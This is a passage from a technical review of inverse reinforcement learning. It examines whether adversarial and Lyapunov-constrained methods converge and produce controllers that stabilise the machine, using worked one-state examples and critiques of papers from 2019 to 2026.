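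The theorem assumes that the program can compute action values exactly. It also assumes that, under every policy, the system can reach any state from any other and the influence of its starting state decays at a geometric rate. The running example violates this second assumption because its state runs off to infinity if nobody acts, and under a good policy it approaches the goal and never moves back out. A noisy machine that hovers around its goal could satisfy the assumption, but only if no policy can make its state run off to infinity. The theorem therefore excludes many of the machines whose stability is in doubt.

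### Why adversarial training can circle

Adversarial IRL treats the problem as a game between a policy and a cost. With costs instead of rewards, the game is

min over policies, max over costs: learner's total cost − expert's total cost − ψ(cost),

where ψ is a regulariser, a penalty that discourages extreme costs. A saddle point is a pair of policy and cost at which neither player can gain by moving alone.

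Even very simple games like this can fail to settle. Suppose one player chooses x to minimise xy and the other chooses y to maximise it. The only saddle point is x = y = 0. Each player takes gradient steps with a step size of 0.5, so x changes by −0.5y and y by +0.5x. The table compares three ways of making these updates from the same starting point. In the last column, the second player's objective also includes a penalty of y²/4.

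| Round | Players take turns | Players move at once | Players take turns, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (0.31, 1.03) | (0.25, 1.38) | (0.38, 0.75) |
| 6 | (−0.97, 0.11) | (−1.83, 0.69) | (−0.42, 0) |
| 9 | (−0.42, −1.02) | (−1.40, −2.34) | (−0.16, −0.32) |
| 12 | (0.92, −0.22) | (2.87, −2.51) | (0.18, 0) |

When the players take turns, the pair (x, y) circles the saddle point forever, because x² + y² − 0.5xy stays constant. When they move at the same time, the pair spirals outwards. The penalty reduces the distance to the saddle point by about 82 per cent each time around. Most of the proofs that adversarial training converges rely on a penalty of this kind.

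The game in IRL is harder than this one because each policy update is itself a step of reinforcement learning. In *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning*, Cai, Hong and colleagues (2019) call adversarial training "notoriously unstable in practice". They attribute this instability to solving the inner reinforcement learning problem only partly, and say it gets worse when the intermediate cost is badly behaved or when neural networks represent both players.

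### A balance point that misses the expert

In *C-GAIL*, Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) used control theory to analyse GAIL, the adversarial method from 2016. In GAIL, the cost comes from a discriminator D, a function with values between 0 and 1 that training pushes up on the learner's actions and down on the expert's. Ideally, the learner's policy ends up equal to the expert's and D equals ½ everywhere. Luo and colleagues wrote training as differential equations, as if the updates were infinitely small, and checked whether this ideal state is an equilibrium.

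Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) has no equilibrium at the expert's policy, because it rewards the learner for acting randomly as well as for imitating the expert. When the learner's policy matches the expert's, nothing pushes the discriminator to change, but the randomness bonus still pushes the policy away. Luo and colleagues conclude that GAIL cannot converge to the expert's policy, even with unlimited data. Removing the bonus would restore the equilibrium, but the bonus helps the learner explore.

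The gap between the learned policy and the expert's depends on the size of the bonus. Suppose a task has one state and two actions, and the expert picks the first action 90 per cent of the time. With a bonus weight of 0.1, the learner and discriminator balance when the learner picks that action 86 per cent of the time. With a weight of 0.001, the learner's figure is within 0.05 percentage points of the expert's. So the result rules out an exact match, but the mismatch may be very small if the bonus is small.

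Luo and colleagues then add a "controller" to the equations, made up of two correcting terms. One pulls D towards ½ with strength k, and the other cancels the push on the policy. They prove that the ideal state is then asymptotically stable for suitable settings, so training that starts close enough to it will converge. Stability here describes the training process, with the policy and discriminator in place of the machine's state. The proof covers only a simplified "one-step" version that ignores how an action changes the next state. It also lets each action's probability change independently, although the probabilities must sum to one.

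The simplified equations suggest why pulling D towards ½ helps. Near the ideal state, and without the bonus, their damping is proportional to how often the expert takes a given action. If the expert takes an action 1 per cent of the time, in a state the learner is certain to be in, each cycle around the ideal state removes only about 12 per cent of the error. Setting k = 1 raises this to about 83 per cent.

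In practice, C-GAIL keeps only the term on the discriminator, because the term that corrects the policy requires the expert's action probabilities, which the program is meant to learn. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this version has no convergence guarantee, even in the one-step setting.

The added term still worked well in the paper's experiments, which used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which most of the standard test tasks involve making a jointed body run. On the Ant task, plain GAIL averaged a score of 2,087 with a standard deviation of 187, and the modified version averaged 2,411 with a standard deviation of 21. The expert scored 2,408. Adding the term to a stronger variant of GAIL shrank the swings in the Ant score during training about tenfold. Late in training, the distribution of states the learner visited was also less than half as far from the expert's as without the term,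 on all five tasks tested. On the Half-Cheetah task, though, behaviour cloning matched the expert's 3,465, slightly ahead of the modified GAIL's 3,435.

### Convergence proofs for the adversarial game

Cai and colleagues prove convergence for linear systems with undiscounted quadratic costs. Their algorithm alternates one gradient step on the policy's gain with one on the cost weights. If the first policy stabilises the system and the step sizes are suitable, every later policy also stabilises it, and the policy and cost weights converge to the only saddle point.

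This works because the total cost is infinite for a policy that doesn't stabilise the machine. In the running example, the sum of x² from a start at 10 is 100/(1 − m²), where m is the multiplier, and it grows without limit as m approaches 1. The policy steps keep lowering the total cost, and if the cost weights change slowly enough, the total stays too low for the policy to reach the edge of stability. A discount would remove this barrier, because a diverging policy can then have a finite total.

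For the proof to hold, the engineer must start with a stabilising policy, and in the running example doing nothing does not stabilise the system. The weights must stay between fixed positive limits. The cost must change slowly enough for stability but fast enough for convergence, and Cai and colleagues need a further condition on the limits and the regulariser to make the two requirements compatible.

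The regulariser also changes the solution. Without it, the policy at any saddle point is the expert's, but with it the learner's totals there differ from the expert's by the slope of the regulariser, unless the weights end up at one of their limits. Suppose the regulariser in the running example is 50(q − 1)², because the engineer's first guess was q = 1, and the weight on u² is fixed at 1. The saddle point is then at q = 0.89 and a multiplier of 0.43, instead of the expert's 0.56 and 0.5. The resulting policy still reaches the goal.

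Guan, Xu and Liang (2020), in *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*, do not require the system to be linear, but they assume finitely many states and actions. They study four common ways of updating the policy. In each round, the program adjusts the reward until it nearly maximises the game's objective, then updates the policy once. The objective must be strongly concave in the reward's parameters, meaning it curves downwards at least as sharply as some fixed parabola. A regulariser can ensure this.

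For all four methods, the shortfall from the best achievable policy falls at least as fast as 1/√T over T rounds. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) achieves 1/T if the problem includes a bonus for randomness. To reach an accuracy of ε, TRPO needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε² with the bonus (up to logarithmic factors) and 1/ε³ without it. The other three methods need 1/ε⁴. The bounds contain a factor of 1/(1 − γ)² or 1/(1 − γ)³, which at γ = 0.99 is ten thousand or a million. As in Cai and colleagues' proof, the regulariser leaves a gap in value between expert and learner. Guan and colleagues bound the remaining difference by ε plus the regulariser's largest value.

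Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2024), in *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm*, prove a convergence result for a program that isn't given the dynamics. They criticize Zeng and colleagues' method for needing exact action values and infinitely long runs, which make it impossible to implement without a model. They replace the infinite runs with runs of random length, which continue after each step with probability γ. On average, the plain sum of the features along such a run equals the discounted sum along an infinite one. At γ = 0.99, runs last about 100 steps on average, and only about one in 23,000 lasts for 1,000 steps, so training rarely includes anything the machine does after step 1,000.

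Renard and colleagues' program finds a reward for which the expert is within ε of optimal, using a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². This assumes that the list of features can express such a reward; if it can't, the remaining error adds to ε. Getting the derived policy within ε of the expert's action probabilities takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε⁴, because a gap of ε in value only limits the difference in probabilities to the order of √ε. They also assume finitely many states and actions, and a simulator that can start a run from any state, which a real robot usually can't do.

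Most of these proofs require a reward that is linear in its features or an objective with a convenient shape. In *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) study rewards given by neural networks with one hidden layer. When the layer is very wide, small changes to the weights change the output almost linearly, so much of the theory for linear rewards carries over. They prove that an algorithm updating the policy and reward once per round approaches the best possible fit. Reaching an error of ε takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε⁸, so halving the error takes 256 times as many.

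The error vanishes only as the networks' width tends to infinity. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used reward networks with two hidden layers of 64 units and a different rule for updating the policy. The program came close to the expert on most tasks, scoring 5,075 against the expert's 5,098 on Half-Cheetah and 4,920 against 5,926 on Ant. These scores are evidence that the method works, but they don't test the theorem.

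### A promise of steady improvement

Training can progress unevenly even if it eventually settles. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, aim for a reward update that never makes the fit worse.

Write J(π, r) for the expected discounted reward of a policy π under a reward r, plus the usual bonus for randomness. Up to a constant, the log-likelihood of the expert's actions is

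ℓ(r) = J(expert, r) − J(best policy for r, r).

Evaluating this for a new reward means solving a new forward problem. Chen and colleagues avoid that by keeping the old policy, which is the best one for the old reward. This gives a surrogate:

S(r) = J(expert, r) − J(old policy, r).

The surrogate is never lower than the likelihood, because the old policy can't beat the best policy for r. To see how much higher it can be, let ε be the largest change between the old and new rewards in any state and action. Such a change moves any policy's total by at most ε/(1 − γ). Therefore

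J(best policy for r, r) ≤ J(best policy for r, old reward) + ε/(1 − γ)
≤ J(old policy, old reward) + ε/(1 − γ)
≤ J(old policy, r) + 2ε/(1 − γ).

The second line holds because the old policy is the best one for the old reward. It follows that

ℓ(r) ≥ S(r) − Cε, with C = 2/(1 − γ).

Chen and colleagues prove this inequality with a larger C, by tracking how a change in reward affects the action probabilities and then the states the machine visits. At the old reward, ε is zero and the two sides are equal. A program that picks the reward that maximizes the right-hand side therefore can't lower the likelihood if it computes each policy exactly.

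But the inequality doesn't guarantee any gain either. The expert's total and the old policy's total each change by at most ε/(1 − γ), so the surrogate can rise by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), and the penalty Cε is always at least that large. With the C that Chen and colleagues derive, any change of reward lowers the right-hand side, so it always peaks at the current reward, and a program that followed the theorem literally would never change its first guess. They mention that a program can get stuck if the right-hand side peaks at the current reward, but leave this problem aside as a known limitation of such methods.

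Zeng and colleagues' analysis offers an easier way to guarantee progress. Under their assumptions, the gradient of the likelihood changes by at most a constant B times the change in the reward's parameters. If the policies are exact, an ordinary gradient step of size 1/B then raises the likelihood by at least the squared length of the gradient divided by 2B.

Chen and colleagues' practical program, PIRO, replaces C with a coefficient that it adjusts during training, and only approximates each policy. The theorem doesn't cover this version. On CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, the theoretical C is about 111,374, while the short derivation above gives 20. A program using the theoretical value scored 19.1, compared with 313.6 for the adjustable coefficient.

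PIRO does well on harder tasks. Chen and colleagues gave each method one expert recording, or ten for the pen task, and averaged the results of five training runs.

| Task | Expert | PIRO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 5,967 | 5,383 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 5,955 | 5,573 |
| Walker | 5,525 | 5,644 | 4,795 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,362 | 3,536 |
| Half-Cheetah | 12,266 | 12,587 | 11,873 |
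| Ant in a medium maze | 26.9 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 1,063 | 254 | 44 |

The comparisons with other methods deserve some caution, because the same method can score very differently from one paper to another. On Ant, with one recording from the same source, the earlier method f-IRL scored 980 in Chen and colleagues' tests, 4,572 in Zeng and colleagues' and 4,854 in Zhang and colleagues'. Differences in tuning or the amount of training could easily affect scores more than the choice of method does.

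### Settled training and diverging machines

Most of these benchmarks reward a simulated robot for running forwards and add up the reward over an episode of at most a fixed number of steps, typically 1,000. A robot that falls over early gets a low score, so the benchmarks detect gross failures. They don't measure whether the robot's state approaches a goal and stays there, since the task is to keep running. An error that grows slowly may also not affect the score before the episode ends.

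Chen and colleagues' test with a simulated lunar lander is closer to that question, because the lander has to come to rest. They learned a reward in still air and then used it to train a policy in wind. Most of the landings they show succeeded, but some failed.

Training can also settle on a policy that makes the machine diverge. Suppose the program in the running example discounts at γ = 0.5 and the engineer limits q to at most 0.1. Many of the proofs assume such limits on the reward's parameters. Matching the expert would require q = 1.96. Even at q = 0.1, the learner's discounted sum of x² is about 226, while the expert's is 114, so the program raises q to 0.1 and stops. Training has converged, with an exact policy and no swings, but the policy's multiplier is 1.06, so the state grows without bound. An engineer who checked the fit would see that it was poor, but a limit of 0.16 would give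 almost as poor a fit and put the machine at the edge of stability.

A policy can also work before training settles. In the model of the lagging policy, q swings between 1 and 0.27 before it settles. Without a discount, every positive q gives a policy that brings the state to zero, so an engineer could stop training at any round and the machine would still reach its goal.

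## Methods that prove convergence, and what they assume

Standard IRL produces stable policies only as a by-product of a good fit, if at all. A smaller group of methods makes stability a constraint on the search. The oldest idea behind them comes from Kalman, who asked in 1964 which linear controllers are optimal for some quadratic cost. An engineer who accepts only such controllers also gets the stability of the linear quadratic regulator, with one exception.

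### Kalman's question as a constraint

Palan, McCauley and colleagues (2020), in *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint*, fit a linear policy to recorded actions by regression and add Kalman's question as a constraint. The state x and action u are now lists of numbers, and the machine follows x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), plus a random disturbance. The engineer knows the matrices A and B. The program looks for the gain matrix K that makes u = Kx match the recordings best, but K is admissible only if there are symmetric matrices P, Q and R with

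Q + AᵀP(A + BK) − P = 0
RK + BᵀP(A + BK) = 0
P ⪰ 0, Q ⪰ 0, R ⪰ I.

Here ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and P ⪰ 0 means xᵀPx is never negative. Q and R weight the state and the action, and xᵀPx is the value function. The second equation makes u = Kx the best action, which turns the first into the Riccati equation. The condition R ⪰ I, where I is the identity matrix, only fixes the scale of the cost.

To see why this forces stability, multiply the second equation by Kᵀ and add it to the first:

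P − (A + BK)ᵀP(A + BK) = Q + KᵀRK.

This is the matrix form of the earlier result that, without a discount, the value falls at each step by that step's cost. K therefore stabilises the machine if Q penalises every non-zero state.

The exception is Q = 0, which the condition Q ⪰ 0 allows. K = P = 0 then satisfies the equations, so applying no control passes the test even in the running example, where the state grows without bound. Palan and colleagues write that constrained policies keep the stability of LQR, but this requires a further condition, such as a positive definite Q or the observability condition described earlier.

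Apart from that exception, the constraint is stricter than requiring stability. In the running example, it allows only the gains from −1.2 to about −0.37 found earlier. The policy u = −0.3x shrinks the state by 10 per cent a step, but it is optimal only for a cost with a negative weight on x². If an expert really does correct the state that weakly, the constrained fit will correct it more strongly than the expert does.

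The search is also hard because the equations contain products of K with P and R. They are linear in the other matrices when K is fixed, and vice versa, but the average of two solutions may not be a solution. In the running example with R = 1, the pairs P = 1, K = −0.6 and P = 3, K = −0.9 both satisfy the equations. Their average is P = 2, K = −0.75, but P = 2 requires K = −0.8. The problem is therefore not convex, and a program that improves its answer step by step can stop at one that is not the best.

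Palan and colleagues alternate between fitting K and fitting the other matrices, while increasing the penalty on any remaining constraint violation. With a large enough penalty, the method converges to a stationary point, but this need not be the best fit, and they call the method a heuristic. A run that stops early satisfies the constraint only approximately, so an engineer should still check the eigenvalues of A + BK, which takes a single calculation.

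### A convex version for linear machines

The products disappear if the engineer first estimates the expert's gain K and closed loop F = A + BK from the recordings. With R chosen in advance, the condition

P = Q + KᵀRK + FᵀPF

is linear in P and Q. The search becomes a semidefinite program, a convex problem for which standard solvers find the best answer. *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* proves that if the estimates are exact, every solution gives a cost whose best policy is the expert's and stabilises the machine. Of course, someone with exact estimates already has a stabilising gain, so what the program adds is the cost.

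With noisy estimates, the exact conditions may have no solution, so the paper relaxes them and minimises the mismatch between gains. As printed, the relaxed version loses the guarantee, because its matrix inequality forces Q to be zero or negative. In the running example with R = 1, the inequality allows P = 0.1, which gives u = −0.11x and a state that grows by 9 per cent a step. Given the expert's exact gain of −0.7, the printed program would return −0.37. The inequality's sign looks like a mistake, but anyone implementing the method should check both Q and the closed loop.

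The paper's treatment of uncertain models raises a more basic problem. If the learner's machine differs from the expert's only in ways that its own actions can cancel, some gain makes its closed loop match the expert's. That gain stabilises the machine, but it may not be optimal for any cost of the form xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The paper's example is a machine with two state variables that halve at every step, where the action affects only the first variable and the controller responds only to the second. The running example has the same problem at u = −0.3x.

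The remedy is to let the cost include a term that multiplies state by action. Every stabilising gain is then optimal for some cost. For u = −0.3x, one such cost is 0.46x² + 3.6xu + 9u², which is positive for every non-zero state or action. But requiring optimality now rules out only unstable gains, so the cost is weaker evidence of what the expert wanted.

### Iterative schemes that stabilise at every step

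Two schemes from 2026 guarantee that the policy stabilises the machine in every round of training. Du, Li and colleagues (2026) treat linear systems with continuous noise and sudden random shocks in *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Problem with Poisson Jumps*. Their program computes the value function of the expert's gain under the current weights, derives an improved gain from it, and raises the state weight until the improved gain is exactly optimal. The weights start positive and never fall, so each gain is optimal for a cost that penalises every state.

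The same steps work on the running example. Starting from q = 0.1, the gains are −0.53, −0.55, −0.57 and so on, approaching −0.7, and all of them stabilise the machine. Progress slows near the end because each correction to q is proportional to the square of the remaining gap in the gain. Getting q within 0.01 of 0.56 takes roughly 500 rounds.

*Inverse reinforcement learning for indefinite mean-field social optimization with multiplicative noise* (Cao, Li and Wang, 2026) extends the guarantee to large populations of identical agents and to costs that may reward some states or actions instead of penalising them. The starting weight must lie below the solution and already give a stabilising gain, and the paper gives no general method for finding such a weight.

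Both proofs assume that the learner shares the expert's dynamics and has the expert's exact gain. That gain already stabilises the machine, so the guarantee is useful mainly to someone who wants a cost function and intends to run the intermediate policies on the machine.

### Why every control Lyapunov function is a value function

Nonlinear machines have no Riccati equation to impose. Tesfazgi and colleagues search over control Lyapunov functions instead, and the idea is easiest to derive in continuous time, which Tesfazgi and colleagues use in their 2024 paper. The machine follows

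ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. Take a function V that is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, with gradient ∇V, and let R be a positive definite matrix of weights on the action. Define

a = ∇Vᵀf and b = ∇VᵀgR⁻¹gᵀ∇V.

If nobody acts, V changes at the rate a. The quantity b is never negative and measures how strongly the controls can change V. The policy

π(x) = −λ(x)R⁻¹g(x)ᵀ∇V(x)

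pushes downhill on V with a strength λ(x) that may vary from state to state. Under this policy V changes at the rate a − λb. Where b is positive, a large enough λ makes V fall. Where b is zero the controls have no effect on V, so V must fall unaided. V is therefore a control Lyapunov function if a is negative at every state other than the goal where b is zero.

Inverse optimality is the result that every such V is also the value function of some sensible cost, meaning one that is positive everywhere except at the goal. It follows from completing a square. Writing V̇ for the rate at which V changes under any action u,

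(½λb − a) + uᵀRu/(2λ) = −V̇ + (u − π)ᵀR(u − π)/(2λ).

We can treat the left side as a stage cost, with ½λb − a as the penalty on the state. Along any path that ends at the goal, the term −V̇ adds up to V at the start, so the total cost is V at the start plus a penalty for every departure from π. Following π makes that penalty zero, so π is the best policy and V is its value function. The cost is sensible if λb > 2a everywhere except at the goal, because the state penalty is then positive there. The engineer can always choose λ large enough for that.

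Stability requires only that λb be greater than a, and the difference matters. Take the one-state machine ẋ = x + u with V = x² and R = 1, so that a = 2x² and b = 4x²:

| λ | Policy | Closed loop | State penalty it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | u = −0.8x | ẋ = 0.2x | −1.2x² |
| 0.75 | u = −1.5x | ẋ = −0.5x | −0.5x² |
| 1 | u = −2x | ẋ = −x | 0 |
| 1.5 | u = −3x | ẋ = −2x | x² |

With λ = 0.75 the machine reaches its goal, but the implied cost rewards it for being away from the goal. If the implied state penalty is positive, the machine still converges when the actuator loses half its strength, because V then changes at the rate a − ½λb, which is that penalty with its sign reversed. With λ = 0.75, the same loss reduces the policy to u = −0.75x and the state grows.

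### Which cost the policy minimises

Tesfazgi and colleagues give an explicit choice of λ, adapted from a formula that Sontag published in 1989:

λ = [a + √(a² + 2bl)]/b,

where l is the expert's state cost. This λ always meets the stricter condition. The implied state penalty works out as l/λ, so the policy minimises the total of

[l(x) + ½uᵀRu]/λ(x).

(The paper omits the half here, but its other equations require it.) At each state, then, the policy trades distance from the goal against effort in the same proportion as the expert's cost does, but it weights some parts of the trajectory more heavily than others. If V has the same contours as the expert's value function, the policy is exactly the expert's.

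The formula needs the expert's state cost, which is what the engineer is trying to find. Tesfazgi and colleagues' program instead fits λ to the recordings and requires only that V decrease. Their optimality theorem therefore doesn't cover the fitted policy, which could be like the one in the second row of the table. An engineer could get the stronger property by requiring ½λb − a to be positive instead of λb − a. This would be no harder to compute but would allow fewer policies.

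### Fitting the function to recordings

Because the policy follows directly from V, the program has no forward problem to solve. It can score a guess at V by predicting each recorded state from the one before. With recordings taken every Δt seconds, the prediction error is approximately

e = next recorded state − [x + Δt(f(x) + g(x)π(x))].

If the expert's noise is normally distributed, the log-probability of V given the recordings is, up to constants, the engineer's prior log-probability of V minus the sum of eᵀΓe over all steps. The matrix Γ gives less weight to errors in directions where the expert is noisy. The recordings need only contain states, since the engineer knows f and g.

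Only the product of λ and ∇V affects the policy. In the one-state example, doubling V and halving λ leaves the policy unchanged, so the recordings can't determine the scale of V.

Tesfazgi and colleagues first applied this idea in 2021, to machines that move in discrete steps within a bounded set of states. They used the policy

u = −β[∇V(f(x))g(x)]ᵀ,

with a fixed strength β and the gradient taken at the state to which the drift alone would lead. In discrete time a stronger push is not always safer, because it can overshoot. In the running example with V = x², the machine converges only if β is between about 0.08 and 0.92.

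The 2021 method represents V by kernel regression, which builds it from many simple functions centred on the recorded states and on the points of a grid. At every grid point except the one nearest the goal, V must fall, on average over the noise, by a margin equal to the grid spacing times the fastest rate at which the fall can vary between points. This margin ensures that V also falls between the points. Close to the goal, no such margin is possible because the fall must shrink to zero. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the machine reaches a neighbourhood of the goal, where it could hover or settle slightly off target.

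A finer grid shrinks the neighbourhood but requires more computation. One test used 11 points along each of two axes, or 121 in all. The same spacing with six state variables would need about 1.8 million points. Tesfazgi and colleagues suggest using a finer grid only where the data or the dynamics require it.

### The sum-of-squares test and the two-step search

The 2024 version removes both the grid and the neighbourhood. It uses polynomials for f, g, V and λ to guarantee convergence to the goal itself from every starting state. A polynomial is never negative if it is a sum of squares, as 2x² − 2xy + y² = x² + (x − y)² is. To test for this, software writes the polynomial as mᵀHm, where m is a list of simple terms such as x, y and xy, and searches for a matrix H ⪰ 0. This search is a semidefinite program, and a solution proves that the polynomial is never negative at any state. To make V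 strictly positive away from the goal, the software subtracts a small positive polynomial before testing.

The sum-of-squares test can reject functions that would have worked, such as x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, which is never negative but is not a sum of squares. Abyaneh and Lin use the same test for planned motions in *Learning Lyapunov-Stable Polynomial Dynamical Systems Through Imitation*. They say the difference between never-negative polynomials and sums of squares is rarely a problem in motion planning, but warn that a badly set solver tolerance can lead to violations of the stability conditions.

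If λ is fixed, the policy depends linearly on the coefficients of V, so fitting the recordings is a least-squares problem. Requiring V to fall is harder, because ∇V appears both in the policy and in the rate of change of V, which makes that rate quadratic in the coefficients. For ẋ = x + u with V = cx² and λ = ½, V falls if c > 1 or c < 0, but not in between. Requiring V to be positive rules out c < 0 here, but with more coefficients the quadratic terms still prevent a convex search.

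Tesfazgi and colleagues therefore split the problem in two:

1. With λ fixed at a first guess, fit V to the recordings. Require V to be positive, and require its gradient to have a positive inner product with the gradient of an earlier guess, such as x₁² + x₂². The gradient of V then cannot vanish away from the goal. Repeat this a few times, using each result as the next earlier guess, and keep the V that fits best.
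2. With V fixed, fit λ(x) to the recordings. Require λ to be a sum of squares, and require V to fall everywhere.

Both steps are convex. The V from the first step doesn't have to decrease under the first guess at λ, because the second step can scale up the control where necessary. If the second step finds a solution, V and λ prove that the policy stabilises the modelled machine, however poor the recordings were.

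### Machines with fewer inputs than states

A lemma in the 2024 paper is meant to ensure that the second step always has a solution. It assumes that ∇V is never zero away from the goal and that V falls unaided wherever g is zero, and concludes that a large enough λ always makes V fall. The proof assumes that b is positive whenever g and ∇V are both non-zero. With as many independent inputs as states that is correct. With fewer inputs, the product gᵀ∇V can be zero although neither factor is. Consider

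ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂, ẋ₂ = u, with V = x₁² + x₂².

This machine and this V meet every condition of the lemma. But the control acts only on x₂, so when x₂ is zero, V increases at the rate 2x₁² whatever the action and whatever the value of λ.

The machine is easy to stabilise, for instance with u = −4x₁ − 3x₂, and V = x₁² + (2x₁ + x₂)² is a control Lyapunov function for it. The first step allows both functions because their gradients are non-zero away from the goal. Good recordings help to choose between them. For this machine, any positive quadratic V whose policy exactly copies a stabilising linear expert, with a constant λ, is a control Lyapunov function. But noisy or narrow recordings could lead to a V that isn't one.

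If the first step returns a bad V, the second step has no solution and the solver will report this. The engineer may therefore get no policy, but the method won't return an unstable one without warning. Even when a suitable λ exists, it may not be a polynomial of the degree the engineer chose, and the lemma doesn't cover that case either.

Such machines are very common. A robot arm driven by torques has twice as many state variables as inputs, because its state includes the position and speed of each joint. Even for a block that slides without friction, with position p, speed v and a force as its input, V = p² + v² fails. When the block is at rest away from the goal, the rate of change of V is zero whatever the force. The paper's test against a known value function used two inputs for two state variables, so the problem couldn't arise there.

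### Known dynamics, one goal and a stabilising expert

The certificate proves convergence only for the modelled dynamics, which may differ from the real robot's. In the one-state example, u = −1.5x stabilises ẋ = x + u, but if the true drift is 1.6x instead of x, the state grows. Tesfazgi and colleagues argue that engineers can often identify a robot's dynamics beforehand or use a low-level controller to impose simple ones. That seems reasonable for many arms moving in free space, but much less so for an arm that touches objects of unknown weight or stiffness. An arm's equations also contain sines and cosines, so a polynomial model only approximates them.

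The proof also assumes that the actuators can deliver any action instantly. For their handwriting experiments, Tesfazgi and colleagues chose degree 8 for V and degree 16 for λ. With a constant g, the action can then grow with the 23rd power of the distance from the goal. Far from the goal, doubling the distance could multiply the required action by about 8 million, so the guarantee for every starting state can't hold on a real machine. Convergence can also fail if a digital controller updates too slowly. For ẋ = x + u, the policy u = −25x converges quickly in continuous time, but with only ten updates a second, the state is multiplied by about −1.5 at each update and diverges.

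Assuming a single goal rules out tasks such as walking, and tasks where several end points are equally good. Tesfazgi and colleagues suggest breaking a complex task into a sequence of single-goal movements. The guarantee then applies to each movement, but a proof for the whole task would also have to cover the switching between movements.

The expert must also stabilise the machine, with noise that fades out at the goal. This assumption ensures that a suitable Lyapunov function exists, but that function may not be a polynomial. For example, the system ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y reaches the origin from everywhere but has no polynomial Lyapunov function. When y starts at 20, x grows about nine-million-fold before it shrinks. Even if the expert doesn't stabilise the machine, the program may return a policy that does, because it imposes convergence on the fit instead of learning it from the recordings.

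A new machine needs a new certificate because a and b both depend on the dynamics. An engineer can keep V and repeat the second step with the new f and g. If that step succeeds, the new policy has the same guarantee. The best policy for the inferred cost on the new machine has no such guarantee unless someone checks it separately.

### Stable movement models

Before this work on IRL, roboticists had guaranteed convergence in a different way, by fitting a planned motion ẋ = h(x), where h gives the desired velocity in each state, and choosing h so that every planned path ends at the goal. A related approach, dynamic movement primitives, typically combines a damped spring that pulls towards the goal with a learned push that fades out. Neither approach requires a model of the machine, because the plan describes only the motion.

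In these methods, the choice of Lyapunov function limits which motions the plan can copy. An early method, the Stable Estimator of Dynamical Systems (SEDS), poorly reproduces demonstrations in which the distance to the goal sometimes increases, as when a hand first moves away to get around something. Abyaneh and Lin attribute this to its simple Lyapunov function. They fit polynomials for the motion and the Lyapunov function together, which allows more complicated paths. The problem is again non-convex because the two sets of coefficients are multiplied together, so they rely on relaxations and a starting guess.

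The guarantee covers the plan, and a separate controller has to make the machine follow it. Suppose the plan is ẋ = −x, the machine is ẋ = x + u, and the tracking controller sets u to a gain times the planned state minus the actual state. With a gain of 0.5, the machine moves according to ẋ = 0.5x + 0.5 × (planned state), so it diverges even though the plan converges to zero. With a gain of 50, the machine follows the plan closely. Tesfazgi and colleagues make the same criticism of an earlier method that uses a "virtual" controller to stabilise the plan, and show that the motion it produces depends heavily on the tracking gains.

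The criticism is weaker for an arm that comes with a good velocity controller. Abyaneh and Lin send the planned velocities to the existing low-level controller of a commercial arm, so they don't have to model its motors. But their method produces a motion without a cost function, so an engineer who changes the machine can't recompute the best trade-off between speed and effort. The old plan still leads to the goal if the new machine can follow it.

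## Experiments that check whether the controller reaches its goal

A stability proof applies to a model of the machine, and a close match with the expert's recordings tests the controller only at the recorded states and times. Finding out where the machine itself ends up requires running the controller from many starting states. This is easiest for machines with linear dynamics, because a formula gives the result of running the controller forever.

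### Linear machines and a noisy expert

Palan and colleagues tested their constrained fit on a randomly generated system with four state variables and two inputs, scaled to be on the boundary between stable and unstable without control. The simulated expert followed the best policy for a cost that weights all states and actions equally, with noise of standard deviation 2 added to each action. Each demonstration was a single state and the expert's action there. They fitted one policy by regression alone and another that also had to be optimal for some quadratic cost, using various numbers of demonstrations and ten random seeds.

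The score was the average cost per step over an endless run, with a random disturbance at every step. On a linear system, this score reveals every failure to converge. In the running example, if the disturbance has variance 0.25 and the policy multiplies the state by m at each step, the long-run average of x² is 0.25/(1 − m²) for m below 1 and infinite for m = 1 or more. The average is 0.33 for the expert's m = 0.5 and 12.6 for m = 0.99.

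Regression alone sometimes produced a policy with infinite cost, but the constrained fit never did. The results were the same when the expert's actions had the wrong sign 10 per cent of the time, and on a model of a Boeing 747 in level flight.

It is unclear how often regression failed. Palan and colleagues plotted this, but they call the plotted quantity the share of finite costs in the text and the share of infinite costs in the captions. They also left infinite values out of the average costs, which makes regression look better than it was. Ten runs without a failure for a given number of demonstrations are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26 per cent.

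The aircraft model also has an error as printed. Pitch is in hundredths of a radian and pitch rate in hundredths of a radian per second, so a step of 0.01 seconds should add one hundredth of the pitch rate to the pitch, but the printed matrix adds the full pitch rate. This makes a small deviation grow by about a third every 0.01 seconds, which does not happen in any airliner. The error may be only a misprint. If it was also in the code, the experiment is still a fair test on an unstable system with four state variables, but that system bears little resemblance to a 747.

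The method that failed here copied actions without inferring a cost, so it was not IRL. The constrained fit finds a cost along with its policy. The experiment is therefore evidence for inferring a cost, at least when the engineer knows the dynamics and uses a quadratic cost without a discount.

### A system built backwards from its value function

For a nonlinear machine, nobody usually knows the true value function, so it's hard to tell whether a program has found it. Tesfazgi and colleagues got around this in their 2024 paper by working backwards. They wrote down a value function for two state variables,

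V = 0.1x₁² + 0.5x₂² + x₁x₂² + x₁⁴ + x₂⁴,

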